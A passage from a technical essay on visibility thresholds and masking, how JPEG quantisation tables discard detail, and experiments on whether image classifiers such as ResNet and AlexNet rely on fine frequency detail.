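where B is the average level nearby. The threshold is 3 levels at mid-grey and 6 at white. On an sRGB screen both are a little over 5 per cent of the light, so the formula agrees with Weber's law, with a k about twice Webvision's value for cones. Below mid-grey the threshold rises again. On a black background, viewers could hardly see a patch 15 levels brighter even when they stared at it, but most easily saw one 30 levels brighter. Fifteen levels above black is only about half a per cent of the screen's maximum light.

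Some kinds of change are easier to notice in dark areas. *BBAND Index* (2020) describes a method for predicting the visibility of banding, the false steps that appear in smooth gradients such as a clear sky. Its developers saw banding even in very dark areas, so they included brightness masking only for very bright pixels.

Texture adds a second threshold, 0.115 times the local contrast. Local contrast is the largest difference in level between opposite sides of a pixel, measured in four directions. Chou and Li, who introduced this kind of model, used the larger of the two thresholds. Yang and colleagues later added the two thresholds and subtracted a quarter of the smaller one to allow for their overlap.

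For the same mid-grey pixel in a flat area, the texture threshold is zero and the overall threshold is 3 levels, so a change of 8 levels should be visible. In a texture with a local contrast of 100 levels, the texture threshold is 11.5. Chou and Li's rule then gives an overall threshold of 11.5 levels and Yang's gives 13.75, so the same change should go unseen. The simple formula sets the threshold too high at an object's outline, where local contrast is high but a clean edge hides little. Yang and colleagues therefore detect edges and lower the texture threshold there. Wu and colleagues instead make the texture term grow more slowly at high contrast and add a measure of how irregular the surrounding pattern is.

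Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two noisy copies of one photograph. Both contain the same total amount of noise, with a typical error of nearly 12 levels per pixel. The noise is easy to see in the copy where it is spread evenly, but they judge it almost invisible in the copy where a just-noticeable-difference (JND) model puts most of it in irregular texture. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) uses a similar map of brightness and texture thresholds for watermarking.

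A pixel's threshold in these models does not depend on how fine the added pattern is or how far away the viewer sits. A second family of models therefore works with frequency bands. Watson, in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images*, designed one for JPEG, which describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave pattern has a basic threshold t, measured with human observers for a given viewing distance. Watson first adjusts t for the brightness of the block, raising it by a factor of about 1.6 when the block's average value doubles. If the photograph already contains that wave with strength c, the masked threshold is

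m = the larger of t and |c|^w × t^(1−w)

With w = 0 there is no masking, and with w = 1 the threshold follows Weber's law. Watson takes w = 0.7 as typical, so a wave ten times as strong as its basic threshold raises the threshold to five times its basic value. Dividing an error by the threshold m expresses it in JNDs, which makes errors in different bands comparable.

Many errors that are each too small to see can be visible together. Watson combines them by raising each to a power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root, and cites experiments in which p was between 3 and 4. With p = 4, a thousand errors of half a just-noticeable difference (JND) each combine to about 2.8 JNDs. So a map that keeps every pixel or wave just below its own threshold does not guarantee that the whole change is invisible.

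Watson's masking formula never lets the threshold fall below t, so it doesn't account for the way a faint background can make a change easier to see. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024), a much newer model for predicting visible differences in images and video, has the same limitation. Such models may overestimate how much change can be hidden in areas that are nearly, but not completely, smooth. Watson's model also leaves out masking between neighbouring blocks and between different waves in the same block.

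### A misreading of Weber's law

People sometimes use Weber's law to explain the opposite of masking. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) want classifiers to rely on features that people can see. In *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, they write that the law explains why people are "more sensitive to detailed regions", such as texture and edges, than to flat ones.

This is true of the detail already in a picture. A boundary between areas of 100 and 150 units of light stands out because the difference is half the darker value, far more than 2 or 3 per cent. But the size of that difference doesn't show how easily people would notice a further change in the same place. The equation contains only the starting intensity, so it gives the same threshold for a flat grey wall and for gravel of the same average brightness. The added change is usually harder to see in the gravel because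 of masking. *Learning to Observe* (2019), a paper on predicting which image alterations people detect, likewise notes that noise and coarse rounding of pixel values are much easier to notice on a textureless background.

Exceptions include faint backgrounds that help detection and changes that break up a clean edge or a regular pattern. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars add that people miss subtle differences in regions of very high spatial frequency, which fits the evidence better than their general statement about detail. They also use Weber's law to explain why people often miss structures in dark areas, but the law predicts that a structure that differs from its background by the same proportion is equally visible in dark and bright areas. People miss more in dark areas because the law fails in dim light.

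## How JPEG discards detail people are unlikely to see

JPEG uses visibility thresholds to make files smaller. The Joint Photographic Experts Group, the committee JPEG is named after, published the standard in 1992. The encoder, the program that writes the file, describes a picture as a sum of waves and stores each wave only as accurately as a viewer is likely to need. Nearly all the loss happens when the encoder lowers the resolution of the colours and later rounds the strengths of the waves.

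### Brightness and colour

A pixel normally has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder converts them into one value for brightness, Y′, and two for colour, Cr and Cb. With everything on a scale from 0 to 1, Ahumada, Watson and Peterson (1993) give the conversion as

Y′ = 0.3R + 0.6G + 0.1B

Cr = (R − Y′)/1.6 + 0.5

Cb = (B − Y′)/2 + 0.5

Every grey pixel has a Cr and a Cb of 0.5. An orange pixel with R = 1, G = 0.5 and B = 0 has a Y′ of 0.6, a Cr of 0.75 and a Cb of 0.2.

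People generally see fine colour patterns less well than fine patterns of light and dark, so most encoders store Cr and Cb at reduced resolution, which is called chroma subsampling. If each pair of neighbouring pixels in a row shares one Cr and one Cb, the file needs two numbers per pixel instead of three. If each square of four pixels shares them, it needs one and a half. The decoder, the program that opens the file, fills in the missing colour values from their neighbours.

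Ashraf and colleagues' measurements cast doubt on this step, because only the yellow-violet resolution limit was low enough to justify halving the resolution. The researchers point out that photographs rarely contain strong contrast at such fine scales, so photographs may not lose much visible detail. Thin red lettering on a green background is more likely to look noticeably worse.

Subsampling also blurs some brightness detail, because Cr and Cb affect brightness as well as colour. On the monitor Ahumada and colleagues use as an example, changing Cr while Y′ stays fixed changes the luminance about a quarter as much as an equal change in Y′.

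### From pixels to 64 waves

The encoder next cuts each of the three channels into blocks of 8 by 8 values. Pixel levels run from 0 to 255, and the encoder subtracts 128 from each so that mid-grey becomes zero. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to every block:

F(u,v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ f(x,y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

The sum covers all 64 pixels, with x and y running from 0 to 7. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for every other value. As in the Fourier transform, each result F(u,v), called a coefficient, measures how strongly the block contains one wave pattern. The DCT, however, uses only cosines and counts in half-cycles, with u half-cycles across the block and v down it. F(0,0) is eight times the block's average level. F(7,0) measures stripes with three and a half cycles across the block, just under the maximum of four that eight pixels can hold. F(7,7) measures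 the finest diagonal pattern, which resembles a checkerboard.

The reverse transform would recover the original pixels from the 64 coefficients. The transform is useful because a few coarse waves account for most of a typical block's contrast, and many of the other coefficients are close to zero.

### Dividing and rounding

The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the answer to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that whole number by the same step:

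stored value = round(F ÷ Q), restored coefficient = stored value × Q

The 64 step sizes Q make up the quantisation table. Suppose a coefficient is 40. With a step of 11, the quotient is about 3.6, so the encoder stores 4 and the decoder restores 44. With a step of 99, the quotient is about 0.4, so the encoder stores 0 and the decoded image loses that wave. The rounding error in a coefficient is never more than half a step.

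ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), an annex to the standard, prints a table for brightness that many encoders have adopted. These are some of its 64 entries:

| Half-cycles down | 0 across | 1 across | 3 across | 5 across | 7 across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 11 | 16 | 40 | 61 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 19 | 58 | 55 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 29 | 87 | 62 |
| 5 | 24 | 35 | 64 | 104 | 92 |
| 7 | 72 | 92 | 98 | 100 | 99 |

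The steps are mostly larger for finer patterns, though they don't increase smoothly. The companion table for the two colour channels generally has larger steps, with 99 in 51 of its 64 places.

The encoder can remove quite strong patterns if they are fine enough. A step of 99 erases the finest diagonal pattern whenever its coefficient is below 49.5. The reverse transform turns a coefficient of 49.5 into a pattern that peaks at ¼ × 49.5 × 0.96, or about 12 grey levels, above and below its surroundings. Around mid-grey, the pattern ranges from level 116 to level 140, a contrast of about 20 per cent in the light from an ordinary screen.

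Most blocks contain nothing so strong. Here are four of the coefficients from a smooth block in a real photograph, with pixel levels between 139 and 163:

| Pattern | Coefficient | Step | Quotient | Stored | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 235.6 | 16 | 14.7 | 15 | 240 |
| Half a cycle down | −22.6 | 12 | −1.9 | −2 | −24 |
| One cycle across | −12.1 | 10 | −1.2 | −1 | −10 |
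| Three and a half cycles across | 1.3 | 61 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding sets more than 55 of this block's 64 numbers to zero, yet nearly every restored pixel is within 5 levels of the original.

The last stage compresses the whole numbers without further loss. The encoder reads them in a zigzag from coarse to fine, which gathers the zeros at the end, where one short code can represent them all. It records the length of any earlier run of zeros, gives the most common combinations the shortest codes, and stores the block's average brightness as the difference from the previous block's. The example block takes a little over 30 bits, compared with 512 bits for its 64 original pixels.

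### Where the step sizes came from

In principle, the step for each wave should depend on how strong an error in that wave has to be before anyone notices. The standard doesn't prescribe any table of steps. Its annex includes example tables, described there as derived empirically from visual thresholds and not necessarily suitable for any particular use. They go back to Lohscheller's visibility experiments, published in 1984, which led to tables for digital television pictures and the displays of the time.

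Those tables came without any rule for other screens or distances. To supply one, Peterson and colleagues measured the thresholds for individual DCT patterns in 1991, with 15 observers and with red, green and blue tested separately. A year later Ahumada and Peterson, in *Luminance-Model-Based DCT Quantization for Color Image Compression*, fitted the results with a curve:

log T = log T_min + K · (log f − log f_min)²

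T is the luminance an error pattern needs to be visible, f is its spatial frequency, and f_min is the frequency at which the threshold is lowest. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the thresholds form a parabola that rises towards finer patterns. K sets its steepness. All three constants depend on the brightness of the display. A pattern's frequency in cycles per degree (cpd) follows from the number of pixels per degree (ppd):

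f = (ppd/16) × √(u² + v²)

The visibility threshold needs a correction for diagonal patterns. A pattern that varies both across and down is the sum of two sets of slanted stripes. The visual system detects these sets partly separately, so the pattern has to be stronger to be seen. At 45 degrees, this raises the threshold by nearly half. The step size is then calculated from twice the threshold, because the rounding error can be at most half a step.

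The model is a convenient approximation. Ahumada and Peterson found, using statistical tests, that two of its three rules for changing with brightness fitted the measurements poorly. They also based the shape of those rules on older data in which observers were considerably more sensitive.

The 1993 version by Ahumada and colleagues added two colour channels. It also flattened the curve for coarse patterns, even though people are less sensitive to them, so that coarse errors invisible up close would stay invisible when the viewer steps back. Stepping back from a screen raises the frequency of everything on it, which could move a coarse error into the range where the eye is most sensitive.

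### What the quality setting changes

Most photo software offers a quality setting. Watson complained in 1993 that such settings usually just multiply the whole table by one number. Code in Skia, a Google graphics library, shows the rule that the widely used libjpeg library follows. For a quality q below 50, the encoder scales the table to 5000/q per cent. For a quality of 50 or above, it scales the table to (200 − 2q) per cent. It then rounds each step and limits it to between 1 and 255. At quality 50 it uses the printed table unchanged, and at 100 every step is 1, according to comments in the copy of libjpeg included with AFNI, a brain-imaging package.

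For the finest diagonal pattern, the rule has these effects:

| Quality | Step | Strongest pattern it can erase | A coefficient of 40 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 levels | 40 |
| 90 | 20 | 2.4 levels | 40 |
| 75 | 50 | 6 levels | 50 |
| 50 | 99 | 12 levels | 0 |
| 20 | 248 | 30 levels | 0 |

The quality number is therefore not a percentage of anything in the picture, and 80 may mean something else in a program with different tables. Quality 75 halves the steps in the printed table. ISO/IEC notes that this usually makes the result nearly indistinguishable from the source, which implies that viewers can often tell the difference when the encoder uses the table as printed.

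### When the loss becomes visible

The finest stripes in a block, with seven half-cycles across and none down, have a frequency of 26 cycles per degree (cpd) on a screen seen at 60 pixels per degree (ppd) and 13 cpd at 30 ppd. The finest diagonal pattern has a frequency of 37 cpd at 60 ppd and 19 cpd at 30 ppd. Doubling the size of a picture on the screen has the same effect as going from 60 to 30 ppd.

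Ahumada and colleagues calculated a full table for one display, with about 36 ppd and an average luminance of 40 candelas per square metre. Their formula gives the following limits at 30 and 60 ppd, with the rest of their example unchanged. A safe step is the largest whose rounding errors should stay invisible on a uniform background, even if every block in a large area has the greatest possible error.

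| Pattern (half-cycles across, down) | Printed step | Frequency at 30 ppd | Safe step at 30 ppd | Frequency at 60 ppd | Safe step at 60 ppd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 58 | 10 cpd | 12 | 19 cpd | 36 |
| 7, 0 | 61 | 13 cpd | 24 | 26 cpd | 100 |
| 7, 7 | 99 | 19 cpd | 52 | 37 cpd | 315 |

At 30 ppd, all three printed steps are too large to keep the damage invisible. At 60 ppd, the steps for the two finest patterns are small enough, but the step for the pattern of medium fineness is still too large. According to this model, visible damage therefore appears first in patterns of medium fineness, and the printed table leaves the widest safety margin for the finest detail.

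These limits would be less than half as large on a modern sRGB screen, where one pixel level near mid-grey changes the light by about 1.7 per cent. The monitor in the example produces light in proportion to the pixel level, and one level is about 0.7 per cent of its average light. With the lower limits, only the finest diagonal pattern would clearly pass at 60 ppd. However, errors rarely reach the maximum. In smooth areas, most fine coefficients are so small that setting them to zero changes hardly anything, and in rough areas texture hides part of the error.

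*DCT Basis Function Visibility* (Watson, Solomon and colleagues, 1994) tested how visibility depends on distance by showing single patterns at 16, 32 and 64 ppd. In a related test at 32 ppd, one of the researchers needed a contrast of 8 or 9 per cent to detect the finest stripes, but only 2 or 3 per cent to detect the coarsest. The printed table can erase about 5 levels of the finest stripes, a contrast of about 9 per cent near mid-grey on an sRGB screen. The loss in a single block would therefore be roughly the least this researcher could see, but the same loss in many adjacent blocks would be easier to notice.

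### What a fixed table leaves out

A printed quantization table is designed for a particular viewing distance, but the encoder has no information about whether someone will look at the photograph on a phone at arm's length or zoom in on a face. It also uses the same quantization steps throughout the picture, even though a gravel path would hide far larger errors than a clear sky.

Watson proposed using his visibility model to compute a separate table for each photograph. His program adjusts the table's 64 steps, in at most ten rounds, until every pattern contributes the same visible error. He reported that pictures consistently looked better at the same file size, but he gave no ratings from viewers. The format limits how far the table can be tailored, because the same one must be used for both the sky and the gravel in a picture.

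The 1994 experiments filled one gap in his model by showing that waves of similar frequency in the same block hide one another. Including this effect nearly halved the part of the measurements that the model couldn't explain. But the data came from a single observer, and all the patterns appeared on an otherwise blank screen.

JPEG can also add edges that weren't in the original picture. The encoder rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks that matched in the original may no longer match. At quality 10, the rounding step for average brightness is 80, so a block's average can change only in jumps of 10 levels. A gentle gradient within a block may also round to zero. A smooth sky then breaks up into flat squares with visible borders. The borders repeat every 8 pixels, which at 30 ppd is 3.75 cycles per degree, close to the frequency to which people are most sensitive. A classifier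 can also use this grid as an accidental clue to where an image came from.

### How a classifier fares on the same files

A classifier receives the pixels that the decoder restores, but no one chose the step sizes to suit classifiers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepN-JPEG*, measured how compression affected the accuracy of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. They trained the network on images saved at quality 100 and tested it at quality 100, 50 and 20. At quality 20, the files were about a fifth of their size at quality 100, and accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. The move from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, a much deeper network, had raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

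They then did the reverse, training on compressed images and testing on images of quality 100, and this time the loss was about 5 points. In both cases the network was tested on images of a different quality from those it was trained on, so some of the loss comes from missing information and some from the mismatch. Training and testing at quality 20 would have helped to separate the two effects.

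The 9-point drop is also weak evidence that networks depend on detail people cannot see. The printed steps are already large enough to cause visible errors, and at quality 20 every step is two and a half times as large, so the encoder damages coarse patterns too. AlexNet is also old, and current networks, often trained on much more varied images, may lose more or less than it did.

Liu and colleagues tested fine detail more directly by removing only the highest-frequency patterns, between three and nine of the 64. Accuracy fell as they removed more patterns, although the files shrank by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. In one picture, removing the top six patterns changed the network's answer from "junco" to "robin", both small birds, although the researchers could hardly tell the two versions apart. The network had been close to undecided, with a score of 19 per cent for "junco" before the change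 and 16 per cent for "robin" after it, so any small change to the picture might have switched its answer.

They also offer a mathematical reason why fine detail matters to a network. The derivative of the network's output with respect to a wave pattern is proportional to that pattern's coefficient, so they argue that a coefficient of zero contributes nothing to learning. But compression changes the coefficients, while the wave patterns are the same for every picture. The derivative with respect to a coefficient depends on the pattern and on how the network responds to each pixel, and it can be large even where the coefficient is tiny. The size of a coefficient is therefore an uncertain guide to its importance to the network.

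### A table designed for networks

Liu and colleagues nevertheless used size as their guide, and it worked well. They sampled images from every class, applied the DCT, and calculated how much each of the 64 coefficients varied from block to block. The more a coefficient varied, the smaller the step they gave it. With δ as the standard deviation, their rule for ImageNet was

Q = 255 − 9.75δ, for δ up to 20

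Q = 80 − δ, for δ between 20 and 60

Q = 240 − 3δ, for δ above 60, but never less than 5

A pattern with a δ of 10 gets a step of about 158, one with a δ of 40 gets 40, and one with a δ of 80 gets the minimum step. The minimum is 5 because AlexNet's accuracy began to fall when the steps for the six most variable patterns exceeded that value. The printed JPEG table uses steps of 10 to 16 for its coarsest patterns.

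The resulting files were about 3.5 times smaller than JPEGs saved at quality 100, and AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets classified them about as accurately. Ordinary JPEG could reach a similar size only at a quality of about 50 or lower, where all the networks lost accuracy. Files saved at quality 100 are very large, though, so the reduction would be smaller compared with the settings people normally use.

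The new table probably does not keep the fine detail that JPEG discards. In natural photographs, coarse waves are stronger and vary more than fine ones, so a rule based on variability mostly protects the coarse waves and gives the fine ones large steps, in some cases larger than the printed 99. The networks seem to have mostly needed greater accuracy in the coarse waves.

This result can be consistent with the loss of accuracy after deleting the finest patterns. Deletion removes a fine wave however strong it is, whereas rounding with a step of 100 keeps any coefficient above 50. The networks may have used fine detail mainly in the few blocks where it was strong, such as along a sharp outline or in coarse plumage, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

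### Compression for people and machines together

The JPEG standard lets the encoder choose the quantization table, so anyone can tune JPEG files for a classifier and ordinary software will still open them. *DeepN-JPEG* did this, and *JPEG Compliant Compression for Both Human and Machine, A Report* (2025) takes a similar approach, aiming for a single file that suits both viewers and networks. The two goals conflict where a network's output depends on precision that no viewer would notice, or where viewers would object to an error that doesn't affect the network.

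JPEG AI, a newer standard from the same committee, replaces the fixed waves with a neural network that converts the picture into an array of learned values, rounds them and packs them into a file. A second network rebuilds a picture from that array for people to look at. The committee also wants programs that recognise or process images to be able to work from the array without rebuilding the picture first.

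A learned encoder keeps different detail depending on how its developers train it. If they reward it for pictures that look right to people, it may drop faint detail that a classifier could have used, much as the old JPEG table does. If they also penalise a classifier's mistakes, it will tend to keep the detail that classifier uses, which may not be the detail another classifier uses. The 64 step sizes in an ordinary JPEG file show which patterns the encoder could have erased. A learned encoder has no such table, so people have to compress test images and measure what is missing.

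## How classifiers come to use fine detail, and how this is measured

If a faint weave is more common in pictures of one class than of another, a classifier can lower its loss by using it, whether or not anyone can see it.

A very simple classifier shows how this happens. Suppose it has to separate two equally common classes, with labels y of 1 and 0. It multiplies the strength a of each wave in the picture by a weight w, adds up the products, and turns the total into a probability p that the picture belongs to class 1. With the usual loss, one training step changes each weight by

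Δw = η × (y − p) × a

where η is a small constant. Over many pictures, these changes cancel out for a wave whose strength has nothing to do with the label. They add up for a wave that tends to be stronger in one class. The formula has no term for frequency or visibility.

The weight on a wave, w, grows in proportion to the wave's amplitude, a. The wave contributes w × a to the total, so early in training its influence grows at a rate proportional to a². Because amplitude falls roughly as 1/f in natural photographs, a wave of ten times the frequency gains influence about a hundred times more slowly, even if it predicts the label just as well. But the weight can keep growing as long as this reduces the loss, so a faint wave may have considerable influence by the end of a long training run.

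A convolutional network can also amplify fine waves directly. Sliding a small row of weights across a picture multiplies each wave by a fixed factor, the filter's gain at that frequency. For the weights −1, 2, −1 the gain is

gain = 2 − 2 cos(2πf)

where f is in cycles per pixel. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the gain is 0.15 for a wave of 2 cycles per image and 3.4 for a wave of 12. If the finer wave starts out with a sixth of the coarse one's amplitude, it comes out nearly four times as strong.

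### Which frequencies networks learn first

However, there is good evidence that neural networks learn low frequencies first, a tendency called spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve from 200 points, where the curve was the sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. Small random changes to the trained network's parameters also damaged the fast waves most. According to the researchers, this happens because a function needs large weights to vary quickly, and training enlarges the weights only gradually.

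They found something similar with pictures of handwritten digits. They added errors to the labels that varied either slowly or quickly from picture to picture. The network soon reproduced the slow errors, which made it worse at classifying new digits. It learned the fast errors only later, so with those errors it classified new digits best partway through training.

However, these are frequencies of the function the network computes, not of the picture. A CIFAR-10 picture is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in the picture, and the function gives every point a score. The function's frequency describes how rapidly the score rises and falls along a path through that space. For example, a score could equal the strength of the finest checkerboard pattern in the picture. It would rise steadily as the checkerboard got stronger, so the function would vary slowly even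 though it depends only on the finest detail. Spectral bias in this sense therefore doesn't keep a network from using such detail.

The two kinds of frequency are still connected in practice. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured spectral bias in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that this bias is sensitive to the coarse waves that dominate natural images. Changes to training that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions that varied faster overall but more slowly near the examples of each class.

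### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Later studies of fine detail in classifiers often start from Wang and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They trained it on whole CIFAR-10 images, split test images into coarse and fine parts at a chosen spatial frequency, and gave the network each part separately. They show eight examples, split at 12 cycles per image. In each, the network classified the whole image and the fine part correctly but misclassified the coarse part, even though the coarse part looks almost the same as the original to a person.

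The effect is striking but not common. In a 2020 blog post, Wang and colleagues put the number of such images at about 600, which is 6 per cent if they all come from CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. In the same post, they claim only that networks have no incentive to learn the coarse part alone, not that networks have a built-in tendency to use fine detail.

Wang and colleagues also compared training on true labels with training on shuffled ones, which a network can only memorise. One network trained on the true labels for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. A second needed 300 epochs to reach a similar training accuracy on the shuffled labels. During training, the researchers tested both networks on coarse versions of the training images. After one epoch, the first network could classify about 40 per cent of the images from waves of up to 4 cycles per image. The second hardly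 learned to classify these very coarse versions. The researchers concluded that a network learns the coarse part of images first when trained on true labels, while memorising shows no such order.

The second half of that conclusion is less well supported, because the curves cover only coarse versions. To memorise random labels, a network has to give different answers to quite similar pictures, so almost any alteration to a picture may change its answer, whichever band the alteration affects.

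Wang and colleagues also looked at batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals inside a network to a similar range. A network with this step did noticeably better on the fine parts of images. They suggest that the rescaling strengthens fine signals that would otherwise be too weak to learn from, which fits the simple calculation above. Consistent with this explanation, batch normalisation helped less when they trained on coarse images only.

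They then trained new networks on only one part of each image and tested them on ordinary, whole images:

| Split, in cycles per image | Accuracy after training on the coarse part | Accuracy after training on the fine part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 20% |
| 8 | 72% | 9% |
| 12 | 75% | 10% |
| 16 | 77% | 13% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent. The right-hand column shows that what a network learns from the fine part alone transfers very badly to whole images. The fine part could still contain substantial information about the class, because a network trained only on fine detail has never received broad areas of light and shade, which hold most of the contrast in a photograph and could easily swamp its responses. Its accuracy on its own training images was above 93 per cent, but a network can achieve that by memorising them, so a fair test must use the fine parts of new images.

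In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) gave each CIFAR-10 training image the coarse part of an image from another class and kept the label that matched the fine part, so the coarse part was useless as a guide to the right answer. When tested on only the fine parts (above 12 cycles) of new, unaltered images, the resulting network was right 64.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.9 per cent for an ordinary network. The fine part therefore holds much information about the class, and an ordinary network either leaves most of it unused or can't use it when the coarse part is missing. Above 16 cycles, where only the finest diagonal waves remain, both networks' accuracy was close to chance.

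### Do people perceive only the coarse part?

Wang and colleagues assume that people perceive only the coarse part. They support this assumption with their printed examples, not with tests of observers, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

At ordinary viewing sizes, people can resolve the detail above 12 cycles in a CIFAR-10 picture. The blog post points out that the fine parts look mostly black, but this may be partly because of how they were displayed. A high-pass filter removes the average brightness, so the remaining values lie around zero, and a screen cannot show the negative ones. Adding mid-grey would make many of the outlines visible.

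Some of Wang and colleagues' own results also count against the assumption. They tested RetinaNet, a network that locates objects in larger photographs, on images split at 128 cycles. Its score fell from 35.6 per cent on whole images to 27.5 per cent on the coarse parts. They say this may be expected, because the coarse images tend to be blurry and some objects may not be clear to a person either. But if people notice the blur, they can see at least some of the detail that the filter removed.

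Stated mathematically, the assumption is that a person would give the coarse part of an image the same label as the whole image. This is often true for images of a frog or a truck. When it is true, people do not need the fine part for this task, but they may still be able to see it.

Wang and colleagues use the same assumption to derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness. If removing the fine part changes the network's answer but not the person's, the network cannot be right about both versions, so anyone allowed to change the image by that much can make it fail. The argument is valid, but the change it needs is quite large. If a picture's pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels and a tenth of its energy is above 12 cycles, removing those waves typically changes a pixel by about 19 levels, more than twice the usual eight-level limit.

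### Smoothing the filters

If fine detail makes a network easy to fool, making its filters less responsive to fine detail might protect it. Wang and colleagues noticed that networks trained to withstand attacks, using images altered to mislead them, tend to have smooth filters in the first layer, meaning that neighbouring weights are similar. They then smoothed the filters of an already trained network directly, by adding to each weight ρ times the sum of its eight neighbours. With ρ = 1, a filter of 3 by 3 weights becomes close to a plain average.

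The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without this smoothing. The attacks could change each pixel by about eight levels, in a single step or in several smaller ones.

| Network | Unaltered images | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 63.1% | 17.1% | 8.6% |
| Trained against attacks | 70.7% | 43.5% | 40.3% |
| Trained against attacks, smoothed | 63.8% | 35.6% | 33.7% |

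Smoothing lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered images by more than 22 percentage points, and under the stronger attack the network still did worse than guessing. Smoothing also lowered the accuracy of the network trained against attacks in all of these tests, though it did help against much larger changes. In the blog post, Wang and colleagues mention other ways of smoothing that also brought only marginal gains, and they conclude that fine detail is one cause of the vulnerability but not the only one.

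The loss on unaltered images is also a poor measure of how much the network relied on fine detail. The later layers had adapted to the original filters during training, and they were not retrained after smoothing changed the signals they received.

### Removing a band from the test images

The same difficulty affects the most direct way to measure reliance, which is to remove a band of frequencies and see how far accuracy falls. A filtered photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the network might misclassify it for that reason alone.

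Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, filtered 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs into frequency bands. They compared a standard MobileNet, a small convolutional network, with copies they trained from scratch on each band.

| Frequencies kept, in cycles per image | Standard network | Network trained on the same band |
|---|---|---|
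| 0 to 145 (almost everything) | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| 0 to 65 | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| 0 to 25 | 29.3% | 66.5% |
| 0 to 10 | 4.6% | 52.0% |
| 15 and above | 19.9% | 71.5% |
| 65 and above | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| 105 to 120 | 0.1% | 52.8% |

The standard network was practically useless when given only the detail above 65 cycles, but a network trained on that detail came within 8 points of the accuracy on whole images. The standard network's failure is therefore almost no evidence of how much information the band contains.

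A large drop in accuracy on blurred pictures can also make fine detail seem more important than it is. Removing everything above 25 cycles lowered the standard network's accuracy by 44 points, but a network trained on the blurred pictures lost only about 7, so the pictures still contained most of what a network of this kind needs. This comparison can't show whether the other 37 points came from reliance on fine detail, the unfamiliar look of the pictures, or both.

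Training on filtered images shows how much a network can learn from a frequency band, but a network trained on ordinary images has all the bands available and may never use that one. High accuracy on fine bands also doesn't have to come from detail that people can't see. A sharp outline produces waves at many frequencies, so a fine band repeats much of the information about shape. Zhang and colleagues found that most classes were about as easy or hard to recognize in one band as in another, which suggests that the bands are largely redundant.

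### Adding noise, changing the data and following the gradient

Another approach keeps the whole picture and adds noise to one frequency band at a time. Yin and colleagues did this in 2019 and found that most networks were more sensitive to noise at middle and high frequencies, according to *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023; a different Wang from the one behind the CIFAR-10 experiments).

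A strong reaction to high-frequency noise shows that the network's filters let that band through, but not that the network needs the natural detail there to classify images correctly. The waves that make up a photograph are weak at high frequencies, so noise of a fixed strength is much larger relative to them.

In 2017, Jo and Bengio changed the Fourier statistics of whole datasets while keeping the objects recognisable to people. Lin and colleagues cite their work as evidence that networks can use fine detail that people do not perceive. If a network does well on one version of a dataset and badly on another, it must depend on something that differs between them. But the changed images are also unfamiliar to the network, and people can recognise a picture even when they plainly see the change.

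Lin and colleagues left the images unaltered and calculated how strongly the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. They then split this response, called the gradient, into frequency bands. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the gradient was strongest at low frequencies early in training, then moved to high frequencies within about 20 epochs and stayed there for the remaining 180 or so. Accuracy on new images rose fastest in the first 15 epochs, so the long period at high frequencies brought comparatively little improvement. However, the gradient describes only very small changes, and a network can be sensitive to small changes in a band but lose little accuracy if the band is removed.

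### Coarse and middle frequencies matter most

Filter tests on a trained network also indicate that ordinary classifiers depend mainly on coarser structure. Lin and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 classified 16 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly from waves of up to 4 cycles, 32 per cent from waves of up to 8, 82 per cent from waves of up to 12, and 16 per cent from only the waves above 12. The network had never trained on filtered images, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that it depends most on waves between about 4 and 12 cycles.

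To find out why, they strengthened the fine waves in CIFAR-10 images with specially trained filters. They used one set of filters for all classes in the first version of the dataset and a separate set for each class in the second, which in effect added the label to each image. They aimed for the same spectrum in both versions. A network trained on the first version was right 15.5 per cent of the time when tested on detail above 12 cycles, compared with 68.2 per cent for one trained on the second and 27.2 per cent for one trained on the original images. Early in training, however, the two networks trained on filtered images responded to the bands in much the same order, roughly following the amount of energy in each.

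So the energy in a band seems to affect how soon a network learns from it, and the band's connection with the label seems to affect how much the trained network relies on it. This fits the experiment with exchanged coarse parts, where training began with the coarse parts, even though they were useless, because they held most of the energy. The filters unique to each class also show how readily a network can pick up a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in a particular dataset but has no stable connection to the object.

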